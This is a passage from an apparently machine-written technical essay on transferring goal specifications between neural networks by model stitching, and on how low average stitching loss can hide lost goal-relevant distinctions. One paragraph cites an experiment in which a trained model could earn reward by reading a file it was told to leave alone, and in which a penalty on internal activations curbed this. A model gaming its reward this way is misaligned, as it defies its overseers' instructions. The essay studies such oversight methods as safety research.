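# Low stitching loss and the preservation of goal-relevant distinctions between neural networks

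## Carrying a goal from one network to another

A neural network passes an input, such as a camera image, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a steering command. Engineers can define a system's goal in terms of what one network computes in those layers. If they later replace that network, the new one does not compute the same quantities in the same form, so they need a map from its internal quantities to the old network's. Model stitching, a technique for comparing networks, trains such a map and scores it by how well a network joined from parts of both does its task. A map can score well on average and still merge situations that the goal treats differently, so a good score does not show that the goal still works as intended.

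### Goals written on a network's activations

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network as a composition of layers, $f = f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_1$, where each layer turns one vector of numbers into another. The vector a layer produces for a given input is the network's activation at that layer. The order of its coordinates is arbitrary, because swapping two coordinates in one layer and the matching weights in the next leaves the network's behavior unchanged. So there is no reason to expect two networks trained from different random initial weights to keep the same information in the same coordinates. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, point out that feeding one network's activations straight into another fails even when the two differ only by such a reordering.

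A single activation coordinate seldom represents a concept people would name, but a combination of coordinates may. A probe is a small predictor trained to predict one concept from activations. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes how to train one for a robot controller by running recorded trajectories through the network, storing the activations at each layer, labeling the recordings with the feature of interest, and fitting a linear function from activation to label.

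Suppose a company runs a warehouse robot that carries bins between shelves. The robot's network turns camera images into driving commands, and a probe at one of its middle layers reads the concept "a person is in the aisle". The company writes a goal specification, a rule that scores situations using concepts read from the network's activations. The rule rewards deliveries and heavily penalises driving into an occupied aisle, so it favours waiting until the aisle is empty before entering. The company then fits new cameras and trains a new network for them, but the old probe cannot read the new network's activations.

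For a concept this simple, the company could label some new images and train a new probe. Carrying the old goal across makes more sense when labels are scarce, and it may be the only option when people cannot label the cases. The warehouse is a useful example because anyone can check the answer.

Some language-model training already uses goals of this type. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's internal features as the reward for teaching a student model to make factually correct claims. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) penalises activations along a direction associated with forbidden tool calls. In its experiment, a model could earn full reward either honestly, by learning a regularity in the task, or by reading a file despite instructions to leave it alone. The penalty cut the rate of reading the file to 0.004 or less. The rate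 of honest solving was 0.71 when the penalty was computed from a frozen copy of the original model, and between 0.48 and 0.60 when it was computed from the model being trained. In the latter case, training changed the network on which the goal was defined, which is a mild version of replacing that network.

*The Pointers Problem* gives the general reason why such goals do not transfer on their own. If an agent reasons with a probabilistic model of the world, its utility is a function of latent variables in that model, which the agent never observes directly. Without the model, the utility function therefore has no inputs.

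### De Blanc's translation of utility functions

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed a way to translate a goal between two models of the world. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, credits that paper with the first definition of the problem. In this literature, an "ontology" is an agent's model of its environment. De Blanc describes an agent that models physics classically and has the goal of holding a region of space at a fixed temperature, which depends on the motion of atoms. If a quantum model replaces the classical one, it may contain no atoms as basic objects, leaving the utility function with nothing to evaluate. De Blanc rejects defining the goal on raw sensory input instead, even though that input stays the same when the model changes, because a reward signal is only a proxy for the changes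 in the world that the builders care about, and the agent may learn to manipulate the proxy.

The proposal leaves the old utility function untouched and builds a function that leads back to it. Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. Given a utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ and a map $\varphi: O_1 \to O_0$, the composition

$$U \circ \varphi : O_1 \to \mathbb{R}$$

is a utility function on the new ontology. The agent takes a state of its new model, translates it into the old model's terms, and looks up the old score. The map may be uncertain, in which case it assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states, and the new state receives the average of their utilities.

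Everything then depends on the choice of $\varphi$. De Blanc works with models that have finitely many hidden states. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. If the two models have the same structure, $\varphi$ should match them up exactly, and if they nearly do, it should nearly match them. To make this precise de Blanc introduces a second map in the opposite direction, called $\varphi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give roughly what the new model predicts, and likewise in reverse. Sensor predictions should also agree. The two maps minimise

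$$\sum_{x}\Big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \varphi^{-1} T_0^x \varphi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x \varphi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\varphi^{-1}),$$

where $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the matrix columns. That divergence measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another and is zero when they coincide. (The printed formula has an extra factor in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix dimensions disagree; the version above follows de Blanc's verbal description.)

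This expression does not include the utility function $U$. The procedure picks the map that best reproduces the dynamics and the sensor readings overall, then uses that map to carry over the goal, whether or not the map preserves the distinctions the goal depends on.

De Blanc's worked example shows when that is harmless. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. A simple hill-climbing search found several local optima, and the best of ten runs mapped the new ends to the old ends with near certainty and split the new middle location about evenly between the old second and third locations. The translated goal gives utility 1 to the right end and 0 to every other location.

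De Blanc also observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true at the ends of the corridor but overstated for the middle. Under the printed matrix, the new middle location maps back to itself only about 28 per cent of the time and otherwise almost always to one of its neighbours, because four states cannot preserve every distinction among five. The goal still carries over because it concerns only the right end. If the goal had been to stand in the old second location, the new middle location would have been assigned a utility of about 0.5.

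De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. It also does not cover continuous models, so it cannot be applied directly to network activations. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when translation is possible at all. They consider two agents whose models make the same predictions about observations but contain different latent variables, and give conditions that guarantee one agent's latent variables are a function of the other's. An update to the online version reports a fatal flaw in a proof that they had hoped would let them present the result in their preferred form without losing generality. A given pair of trained networks may not meet such conditions, so in practice researchers fit a map and test it.

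### Stitching two networks together

*Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2014) introduced the standard test of whether two image-recognition networks capture the same information. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early part of one network to the late part of the other through a trainable "stitching layer" and checked whether the hybrid performed as well as the originals.

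The notation of Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, is the cleanest. Write $f_{\le i}$ for the first $i$ layers of network $f$, and $g_{>j}$ for all the layers of network $g$ after layer $j$. The stitched network is

$$g_{>j} \circ T \circ f_{\le i}.$$

An input passes through the early layers of $f$, the stitching layer $T$ maps the resulting activation into the activation space of $g$ at layer $j$, and the later layers of $g$ compute the output. Training changes only $T$. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, call $f$ the sender and $g$ the receiver.

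When a goal is carried to a new network, the new network is the sender and the old network, which holds the goal, is the receiver. $T$ takes the place of de Blanc's $\varphi$ and maps in the same direction, from the new network to the old. For a situation $x$, the goal specification computes $U(g_{\le j}(x))$ on the old network and $U(T(f_{\le i}(x)))$ on the new one.

*A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arrangement to self-driving systems in which engineers update the perception network but keep the old driving policy, because retraining and revalidating the policy is expensive. In a simulator, the original system had a driving score of 98.58 out of 100. The score fell to 34.91 when the team swapped in a second perception network, identical except for its random starting weights, without any map between it and the policy. A linear stitching layer,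 fitted on 2,048 pairs of activations, restored the score to 96.00. When the cameras changed too, the score was 43.79 with a linear map and 91.19 with a small convolutional one. Li and colleagues present these results as evidence about the driving task and explicitly do not claim that the two networks' internal spaces are equivalent.

A stitching layer $T$ has to be simple, usually an affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a constant vector). Bansal and colleagues explain that a sufficiently powerful $T$ could learn to turn any activation into any other, so the test would measure what $T$ can do and reveal little about the sender. As a check, they stitched an untrained network with random weights into a trained one. The hybrid performed badly, especially when the join was late in the network, so their stitching layers were not solving the task alone.

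There are two common ways to train $T$. Task-loss matching makes the combined network's outputs correct:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_{>j}(T(f_{\le i}(x))),\, y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution used for stitching, $y$ is the correct answer for input $x$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task's error measure. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) mostly replaced $y$ with the receiver's own output, which trains the hybrid to imitate the receiver, including its mistakes. They tried both versions and found the results highly correlated.

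Direct matching ignores the task and makes $T$ reproduce the activation that the receiver itself would have had:

$$\min_T \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\big\| T(f_{\le i}(x)) - g_{\le j}(x) \big\|\Big].$$

This needs no labels. For an affine $T$, it is a linear least-squares problem, which Balogh and Jelasity solve with as few as 100 training images to initialize task-loss matching. It does require running both networks on the same situations, so in the warehouse, the company would mount the old and new cameras side by side for a few shifts and record from both.

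Task-loss matching accepts any activation from $T$ that the receiver's later layers turn into the right answer. Direct matching penalises a given error equally in every direction, whether or not the later layers are sensitive to it. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that frozen later layers can amplify a small mismatch at the join into a large one by the end of the network. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) calls output matching potentially too forgiving and direct matching potentially too penalising.

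However $T$ was obtained, researchers usually judge it by the stitching loss, the average task error of the stitched network on the distribution used for stitching. By the usual criterion, stated by Smith and colleagues, stitching succeeds if the stitched network's test accuracy is at least that of the unstitched receiver. Others report accuracy relative to the receiver's, or the "stitching penalty" of Bansal and colleagues, which is the stitched network's loss minus the receiver's. A penalty of zero or below counts as full success, and experiments from 2021 onwards have come close to zero for many pairs of networks.

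Some recent work is closer to de Blanc's setting. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict how a situation will change. It stitches the early layers of one frozen model to the later layers of another and measures how often the hybrid plans successfully. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two sets of activations count as functionally similar for a task only if a good stitcher exists in each direction, which resembles de Blanc's use of a pair of maps. Both papers still judge a map by its results on a task.

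### Two properties of a map

A goal-relevant distinction is a difference between two situations that changes how the goal specification scores them or which action it favours. For the warehouse robot, whether an aisle has a person in it is a goal-relevant distinction, but the colour of the bins is not.

A map preserves task performance if the stitched network's average error on $\mathcal{D}$ is no higher than the receiver's own. It preserves goal-relevant distinctions over a stated set of situations if every pair in the set that the goal specification distinguished on the old network's activations is still distinguished in the same way on the mapped activations. The set may include situations that are rare in $\mathcal{D}$ or missing from it. The first property depends on how the later layers $g_{>j}$ use the mapped vector, and the second depends on what $U$ reads from it. If the later layers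 make little use of the "person in the aisle" reading during ordinary shifts, minimizing the task loss does little to make $T$ preserve that reading.

The driving study shows how the measures can disagree. In its hardest case, Li and colleagues stitched a perception network trained on real streets into a policy trained in a simulator. The convolutional stitcher brought the driving score to 89.88, about 91 per cent of the original system's score. They also passed the mapped activations to the old system's decoder, which draws a labelled map of the road from above. The map's overlap with the truth was 0.499, about 83 per cent of the 0.601 reached with the old perception network. Some of the shortfall may come from the real-street network, which did poorly on simulated scenes even with its own decoder. Still, the car drove rather better than the decoded map would suggest. The driving test consisted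 of one manoeuvre, a right turn without traffic lights followed by a merge into dense traffic, so the score gives little assurance about a goal that depends on some other part of the scene. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point about functional comparisons in general, noting that close agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that those inputs were easy.

Low stitching loss does not imply that a map preserves goal-relevant distinctions, nor the reverse. A map that sent every occupied aisle to one fixed activation and every empty aisle to another could perfectly preserve the distinction between aisles with and without a person, yet leave the robot unable to find a shelf. The opposite failure is harder to notice. Suppose $T$ sends the new network's activation for an occupied aisle to a vector that the old probe classifies as "empty". The map has then collapsed the distinction, meaning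 that it sends two situations that should stay distinct to activations the receiver treats alike, and the transported goal favours driving in. The stitched network could still match the old one's commands throughout a recorded shift in which nobody entered an aisle.

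## How a low average loss can hide a lost distinction

A stitcher can merge occupied aisles with empty ones even when the recordings include people. Merging them adds little or nothing to the average loss if people are rare in the data, if the driving task never depends on whether someone is there, or if a person's presence always coincides with some other cue.

### Rare situations

Suppose a person appears in one camera frame in 10,000, and a stitcher that keeps occupied and empty aisles apart has an average task loss of 0.3000. Another stitcher merges them, which adds 2 units of loss on every frame with a person and changes nothing elsewhere. Its average loss is

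$$0.3000 + \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 2 = 0.3002.$$

An ordinary test would probably not detect the difference. If the loss on single frames has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 10,000 test frames has a standard error of 0.005, which is 25 times that difference.

Suppose the goal specification scores a routine move at 1 and a collision at −1,000. If the merged map sends the robot into every occupied aisle and each entry ends in a collision, expected value falls by about 1,000/10,000 = 0.1 per frame, roughly a tenth of the robot's usual score. The task loss rose by less than 0.1 per cent. The two changes differ so much because each error lowers the goal score by about 1,000 but adds only 2 to the task loss. Rarity scales both averages down equally, so it does not explain the mismatch alone, but it makes the increase in task loss too small to notice.

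The training data may also contain no person at all. For 10,000 independently drawn frames, the probability of that is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Stitchers often train on less data. The linear map in the driving study was fitted to 2,048 activation pairs, and with that many frames the probability is 0.81. *Frequency Matters* (2026) describes the same problem in model compression, where small random calibration sets (128 samples, for example) tend to leave out rare material.

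Checking the finished map also takes data. If the map is wrong on 1 per cent of person frames, it gets $n$ independent ones right with probability $0.99^n$. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence, the company needs $0.99^n \le 0.05$, or about 300 person frames without an error. Collecting that many through ordinary recording would take about three million frames. Consecutive frames of one worker crossing one aisle aren't independent, so 300 of them are closer to one test than to 300. The company can get around the shortage by oversampling occupied aisles, provided it knows which rare case to look for.

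An image classifier's average accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on one group. *CIFA* (2026), an audit of face-analysis networks, divides test images into subgroups by combinations of personal attributes and image context. On one dataset, a network classified 92.34 per cent of all faces correctly but only 65.91 per cent in its worst subgroup. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) compared several ways of rebalancing the training classes on four benchmarks. Apart from one method that threw away much of the data, the methods had nearly the same average accuracy but differed much more in accuracy on the worst group. The average alone would therefore have given a developer little basis for choosing between them.

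Compression is a closer parallel to stitching, because engineers replace a network's internal computation with an approximation and then judge the result by its average performance. They may prune the network (delete weights) or quantize it (store each weight with fewer bits). *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) found that heavy pruning barely changed overall accuracy but worsened predictions on less frequent kinds of image. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, tested four pruning methods on chest X-rays and skin images. In the X-ray data, the most common label had 507 times as many training examples as the rarest. With every method, performance generally fell earlier and further on rare conditions than on common ones, although some conditions were exceptions.

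Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TARQ*, trace the effect to the loss itself. They quantize speech-recognition models by choosing low-precision weights that reproduce each layer's original output as closely as possible on sample recordings, much as direct matching does. If rare words make up a fraction $p$ of the positions, the average loss splits into

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-p)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{common}} + p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rare}}.$$

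In their data $p$ was about 0.07, and every quantization method they tried did more harm on rare words than on common ones. Running one method for more iterations on the same average loss cut a relative measure of its reconstruction loss from 0.94 to 0.67, but errors on rare words did not fall and sometimes rose. On one model, giving rare and common words equal total weight in the loss cut the rare-word error rate from 47.58 to 44.63 per cent and the overall error rate from 9.48 to 9.26 per cent. Likewise, a stitcher that has lost a rare distinction may not recover it through longer training on the same average loss.

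Rarity does not always lead to damage, however. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) measured the share of original accuracy that compressed language models kept on questions about popular and obscure subjects. On one question set, the models nearly always kept a larger share on the obscure subjects, and on another they did so less consistently. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that opposing changes can cancel in a group average, so it compares each word with itself before and after compression. The arithmetic above shows that an average would not reveal the loss of a rare distinction, so finding out whether a particular map has lost one requires a separate measurement.

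Rare concepts may be harder to map between two different networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found that models' representations of words agree less for rarer words. On most of its measures, agreement fell almost linearly as 1/√(word frequency) rose.

### Why squared error neglects rare features

Direct matching usually minimizes squared error, which makes the cost of dropping a feature easy to calculate. Suppose a feature is present with probability $p$ and, when present, adds an amount $a$ along its own direction in the activation. A map that ignores the feature can do no better than output its average, $pa$, every time. The expected squared error is then the feature's variance,

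$$p a^2 - (pa)^2 = p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

If a person appears in one frame in 10,000 and the signal for that person has strength 10, the signal's variance is about 0.01. A feature present in half of all frames with strength 1 has a variance of 0.25. The person signal is ten times as strong, but dropping it adds only a twenty-fifth as much to the average loss.

A linear map of rank $k$ can vary its output along only $k$ directions, so it may not be able to preserve every feature. If the features are uncorrelated and have orthogonal directions, the rank-$k$ map with the lowest squared error keeps the $k$ features with the largest variance, which are the leading principal components. Unless a rare feature is very strong when present, it has low variance and is among the first to be dropped.

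A full-rank affine map has no such limit and can keep the person signal if the training data contain enough people. But engineers often add ridge regularization, a penalty on large weights, and this too shrinks the weights on rare features most. It multiplies the weight on an uncorrelated feature of variance $v$ by $v/(v+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the common feature keeps 96 per cent of its weight and the person feature keeps half.

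Nonlinear networks can represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained small networks to compress many features through a narrow layer and reconstruct them. For features of fixed strength, their formula for the loss from leaving one out reduces to the same $p(1-p)a^2$. When the layer was still too narrow for all the features, the networks were more likely to represent the frequent ones.

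Variance is also a poor guide to what a network uses. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that 2 of the 768 dimensions at one layer of GPT-2, an early language model, held 90 per cent of the variance. Keeping eight dimensions preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but gave a perplexity of 3,441. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a model with a perplexity that high is useless. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compressed a language model's final layer, which turns activations into word predictions. Removing the layer's smallest directions damaged the predictions, but choosing directions by their expected effect on the predictions avoided this damage.

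One very large direction can make a reconstruction score almost meaningless. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. In some language models a single direction holds up to 99.9 per cent of the activation variance. If that direction has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the autoencoder rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

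$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside that direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside that one direction unexplained. The headline score understated the error there by a factor of about 890. A direct-matching score on the same activations would have the same weakness, because it also averages squared error.

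*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that an autoencoder that has learned the wrong features can even have lower squared error than one built from the true features. This happened in artificial data with known features, where the autoencoders with lower error had learned mixtures of those features.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, propose an error measure that does not depend on frequency. For each true feature $j$, let $I_j$ be the set of inputs in which it is present. Let $c_{ij}$ be its true contribution to the activation for input $i$, and $\hat c_{ij}$ the contribution of the learned feature that best matches it. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the frequency-invariant feature reconstruction error is

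$$r_j = \frac{\sum_{i \in I_j} \|c_{ij} - \hat c_{ij}\|^2}{\sum_{i \in I_j} \|c_{ij}\|^2}, \qquad \text{FIFR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j,$$

where $m$ is the number of features. A map that misses a feature completely has $r_j = 1$ for it, whether the feature appears in half of all frames or in one frame in 10,000. Wang, Quach and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data with 32 known features, three of them active in each input, and varied how unequal the frequencies were. Across several types of autoencoder, the new error tracked how well the true features had been recovered much better than ordinary squared error did.

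The measure has limits as a test of a carried goal. It requires the true features, which researchers have in artificial data but rarely in a real network. It scores each feature only on inputs where the feature is present, so a map that marked a person as present in every frame would get a perfect score for "person". It is also still an average, now over features, so completely losing one feature out of 1,000 adds only 0.001. For the warehouse, the value of $r_j$ for "person" and a count of false alarms would be more useful than the average.

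### Distinctions that cost nothing to lose

People need not be rare for a map to lose them. Suppose a laser scanner on the robot stops the wheels whenever something is in front of it, so the driving network gives the same commands whether or not someone is in the aisle. A middle layer may still contain a readable "person" signal that the later layers ignore. Write $v$ for the direction of that signal. If

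$$g_{>j}(z + cv) = g_{>j}(z)$$

for every activation $z$ and every number $c$, a stitcher trained by task-loss matching can put anything at all along $v$ without changing its loss. Ten million frames full of people would not help. Direct matching does penalise the error, although it weights the person signal only by its variance.

Direct matching gives no protection when two cues always coincide. Suppose a ceiling lamp comes on whenever someone enters an aisle. Let $x_1$ be 1 if a person is present and $x_2$ be 1 if the lamp is on. In the recordings $x_1 = x_2$, so any map that computes the old network's person signal as

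$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

is exactly right on every frame. If the new network encodes both cues equally strongly along separate directions, the least-squares solution with the smallest weights sets both to one half. When the lamp fails, the signal for a person drops to half its usual strength and may fall below the old probe's threshold. A map with $w_1 = 0$ would give the reading for an empty aisle.

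The image benchmark Waterbirds shows how correlated cues can affect a classifier. Its pictures show land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and in training the background usually matches the bird. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that when the background matched in 95 per cent of training images, ordinary training reached 90.7 per cent average test accuracy, but 64.9 per cent on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. When the background always matched, the figures were 74.8 and 46.4 per cent. Experimenters can create the same situation in a stitching test by training the networks on correlated cues.

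### Missing information, restricted rules and poor fitting

When a system performs badly after stitching, the map may have destroyed information, or the component that reads its output may not be using information that is still there. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives a way to tell these apart. Li and Shen study a controller that receives only a few features of a language model's activations and decides whether the model should ask for clarification, decline a request or assist with it. They call the controller's input decision-sufficient if the best possible controller with that input could match one given the full state, meaning the situation, the policy in force and the evidence on record.

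They compare four average losses, all with the same actions, situations and scoring:

- $R_{\text{full}}$ is the lowest loss possible with the full state.
- $R_Z^\star$ is the lowest loss possible with the restricted input $Z$.
- $R_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the lowest loss possible with that input and a limited family of rules $\mathcal{D}$, such as linear ones.
- $R_{\hat\delta}$ is the loss of the rule $\hat\delta$ that someone actually fitted.

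Each loss is at least as large as the one before it, and the total excess splits exactly:

$$R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\text{full}} = \underbrace{(R_Z^\star - R_{\text{full}})}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{(R_{\mathcal{D}} - R_Z^\star)}_{\text{restricted rules}} + \underbrace{(R_{\hat\delta} - R_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{fitting}}.$$

Only a different input can remove the first term, which measures missing information. A richer family of rules can shrink the second, and better data or optimization can shrink the third. In one test on a Qwen2.5 model, with 16 on/off features as input, the three terms were 0.060, 0.047 and 0.022. Letting the rules use interactions between pairs of features reduced the second term to 0.007.

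For an input with finitely many values, we can calculate $R_Z^\star$ by grouping the situations that produce the same input into a cell, finding the action with the lowest average loss in each cell, and adding up those losses, weighted by each cell's probability. If every situation has nonzero probability, the missing-information term is zero exactly when each cell has an action that is best for every situation in it. Merging two situations is therefore harmless if the same action is best in both.

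In a stitched system, the mapped activation takes the place of $Z$. If the map sends an occupied aisle and an empty aisle to the same vector, then by Li and Shen's argument no later processing can separate them. Exact merging will be unusual with an affine map, because activations are continuous and two camera frames seldom give identical vectors. More likely, the vectors will differ but the frozen old probe will put both on the "empty" side of its threshold. In Li and Shen's terms, this excess comes from a restricted rule. If a new probe trained on the mapped activations reliably finds people in fresh data, the information survived the map. But the goal has still failed, because its specification uses the old probe. Li and Shen also warn that an unrestricted rule can memorize a finite set of distinct vectors, so a zero gap on recorded activations does not guarantee a zero gap on new ones.

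### Average regret and maximum regret

Regret is the loss above that of the best available action in a given situation. For a group of situations $W$ that share one input, Li and Shen define two quantities. The first, $\kappa$, is the lowest average regret that a single choice can achieve across the group. The other, $\Gamma$, is the lowest possible maximum regret. The choice may be random, such as driving with probability one half. If $\beta$ is the probability of the rarest situation within the group, then

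$$\beta\,\Gamma \;\le\; \kappa \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

For any choice, the situation with the largest regret has probability at least $\beta$, so it contributes at least $\beta$ times that regret to the average. The average also cannot exceed the largest regret. Taking the best choice on each side gives the inequality.

In the warehouse, a map that merges occupied and empty aisles creates a group with $\beta = 1/10{,}000$. Driving into an occupied aisle has a regret of 1,000, and waiting outside an empty one has a regret of 1, the value of the missed move. The policy with the lowest average regret always drives, even into aisles with people in them, which gives $\kappa = 0.1$, the same loss per frame as before. The policy with the lowest maximum regret almost always waits, which gives $\Gamma \approx 1$.

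If a needless stop also carried a loss of 1,000, perhaps because the bins held urgent medicines, $\kappa$ would still be 0.1. But $\Gamma$ would be 500, because the best the robot could do is drive half the time. The same average regret can therefore occur with a maximum of 1 or 500. For an average of 0.1, the inequality guarantees only that the maximum is at most 1,000. If $\kappa$ is exactly zero and every situation has positive probability, $\Gamma$ is zero too, but a small positive average still allows large regret in rare situations.

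### Conflicts that pairwise checks miss

A natural way to test a map is to take pairs of situations it has merged and ask whether one action would be acceptable in both. Li and Shen show that this is not enough. Their example has three situations and three actions, with these losses:

| | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Situation 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Situation 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

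Asking is best in situations 1 and 2, assisting is best in 1 and 3, and declining is best in 2 and 3. Each pair of situations passes because it shares a best action, but no action is best in all three. Even choosing among the three actions at random with equal probabilities leaves a regret of one third in each situation.

Li and Shen prove that a minimal conflict, one that disappears if any situation is removed, never involves more situations than there are actions. The company therefore only has to check pairs of situations if its warehouse robot can only drive or wait, but must check groups of three if the robot can also call a human operator. Checking pairs is enough for any number of actions if each situation has a single best action and the tolerated regret is less than half the smallest gap between a best and a second-best action.

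It is unknown how often such conflicts occur in practice. Li and Shen built a controlled example in which three situations gave the controller the same input. They also searched their natural-language data for such a conflict, but new tests did not confirm the candidate they found.

### The SmolLM2 audit

Li and Shen's main experiment uses human ratings of responses from SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model. They wrote synthetic situations, each with a governing policy and the relevant evidence, and had the model respond to each one once by asking, once by declining and once by assisting. Two people independently scored 528 responses to 176 situations for safety, adherence to policy, usefulness, factual accuracy and overall quality. The loss is one minus the weighted score, on a scale from 0 to 1. Safety and policy adherence each count for 30 per cent of the score.

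The controller saw the policy text and two on/off features from a sparse autoencoder. Li and Shen repeated the test with an independently trained autoencoder and calculated the missing-information gap for each:

| Situations | Autoencoder | Gap, features only | Gap, features and policy text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 from new policy areas | A | 0.1484 | 0.1166 |
| 96 from new policy areas | B | 0.1334 | 0.1082 |
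| 80 from the original collection | A | 0.0776 | 0.0345 |
| 80 from the original collection | B | 0.0990 | 0.0353 |

The policy text narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. On the new areas, the lower 95 per cent confidence bounds with policy text were 0.0935 and 0.0901. The 96 new situations are the better test because the original sample includes policy areas that Li and Shen had used to choose the features.

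One pair of requests shows where the loss comes from. The first asked for an acknowledgment, an accessible meeting and a referral, and the second asked for fabricated supporting documents. The same policy applied to both, and both features were off for each. Assisting had a loss of 0.000 on the first request and 0.800 on the second, while declining had losses of 0.525 and 0.100. A controller that could tell the requests apart would assist with the first and decline the second, for an average loss of 0.050. A controller that couldn't tell them apart would do best by declining both, for an average of 0.3125. Li and Shen picked this pair after looking at the data, so it can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

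Two on/off features can take four combinations, enough to label each situation with the best of three actions, so the number of features is not in itself the obstacle. The selected features divide the situations in the wrong places. Li and Shen ranked features one at a time by how much each reduced loss and did not search for the best pair. Larger feature sets eliminated many of the gaps on the evaluated situations, but this may only mean that each situation had received its own code.

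The gaps are exact for the recorded scores, but those scores are noisy, and picking the lowest of several noisy losses can distort a gap. The confidence bounds reflect variation between policy areas, not errors in generating or rating responses. Human and automatic ratings of the same responses agreed only loosely, with a rank correlation of 0.379. The gap of 0.1166 is a difference in rated quality, not a probability of unsafe behaviour. On the safety scores alone, the gaps on the new areas were 0.0521 and 0.0312, without confidence bounds. The experiment used one model and no stitcher, and it does not show whether the distinction was lost in the model's own activation, the autoencoder, the choice of two features or their reduction to on and off.

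## What a successful stitch proves in theory

Suppose a stitched network does its task as well as the receiver did alone. Without further assumptions, this proves only that the sender's activations contain enough information to do the task at that level, and that at least one permitted stitcher can put that information into a form the receiver's later layers can use. The activations must contain the information because everything after the join works only from them, and later processing cannot add information about the input.

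In one case, the lowest stitching error does not depend on the receiver. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, consider a stitch placed just before a linear final layer. Let $z$ be the sender's activation, $S$ the stitching matrix and $H$ the receiver's final layer, so the output is $HSz$. If the rows of $H$ are linearly independent, then for any matrix $V$ of the right shape, the stitcher $S = H^{+}V$ gives $HS = V$, where $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $H$. Training the stitcher therefore amounts to training a new linear final layer for the sender. The lowest stitching error equals the lowest error the sender could reach with such a layer, and it would be the same for any other receiver that has as many outputs and meets the same condition.

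### Joining clusters to arbitrary targets

If the join is earlier, the receiver's remaining layers are nonlinear, so this argument no longer applies. A similar limit arises because a classifier's activations for inputs of the same class tend to be similar and form a cluster. Suppose the sender has $K$ clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_K$ in $d$ dimensions. For each cluster, let the target $t_k$ be any activation that the receiver's later layers turn into the desired output.

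If the centres are affinely independent, one affine map sends every centre exactly to its target. Affine independence means that the differences $c_2 - c_1, \dots, c_K - c_1$ are linearly independent. Put these differences into the columns of a matrix $C$, and the differences $t_2 - t_1, \dots, t_K - t_1$ into the columns of a matrix $R$. Then define

$$T(z) = W(z - c_1) + t_1, \qquad W = R\,(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}.$$

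Since $WC = R$, we get $T(c_k) = (t_k - t_1) + t_1 = t_k$ for every $k$.

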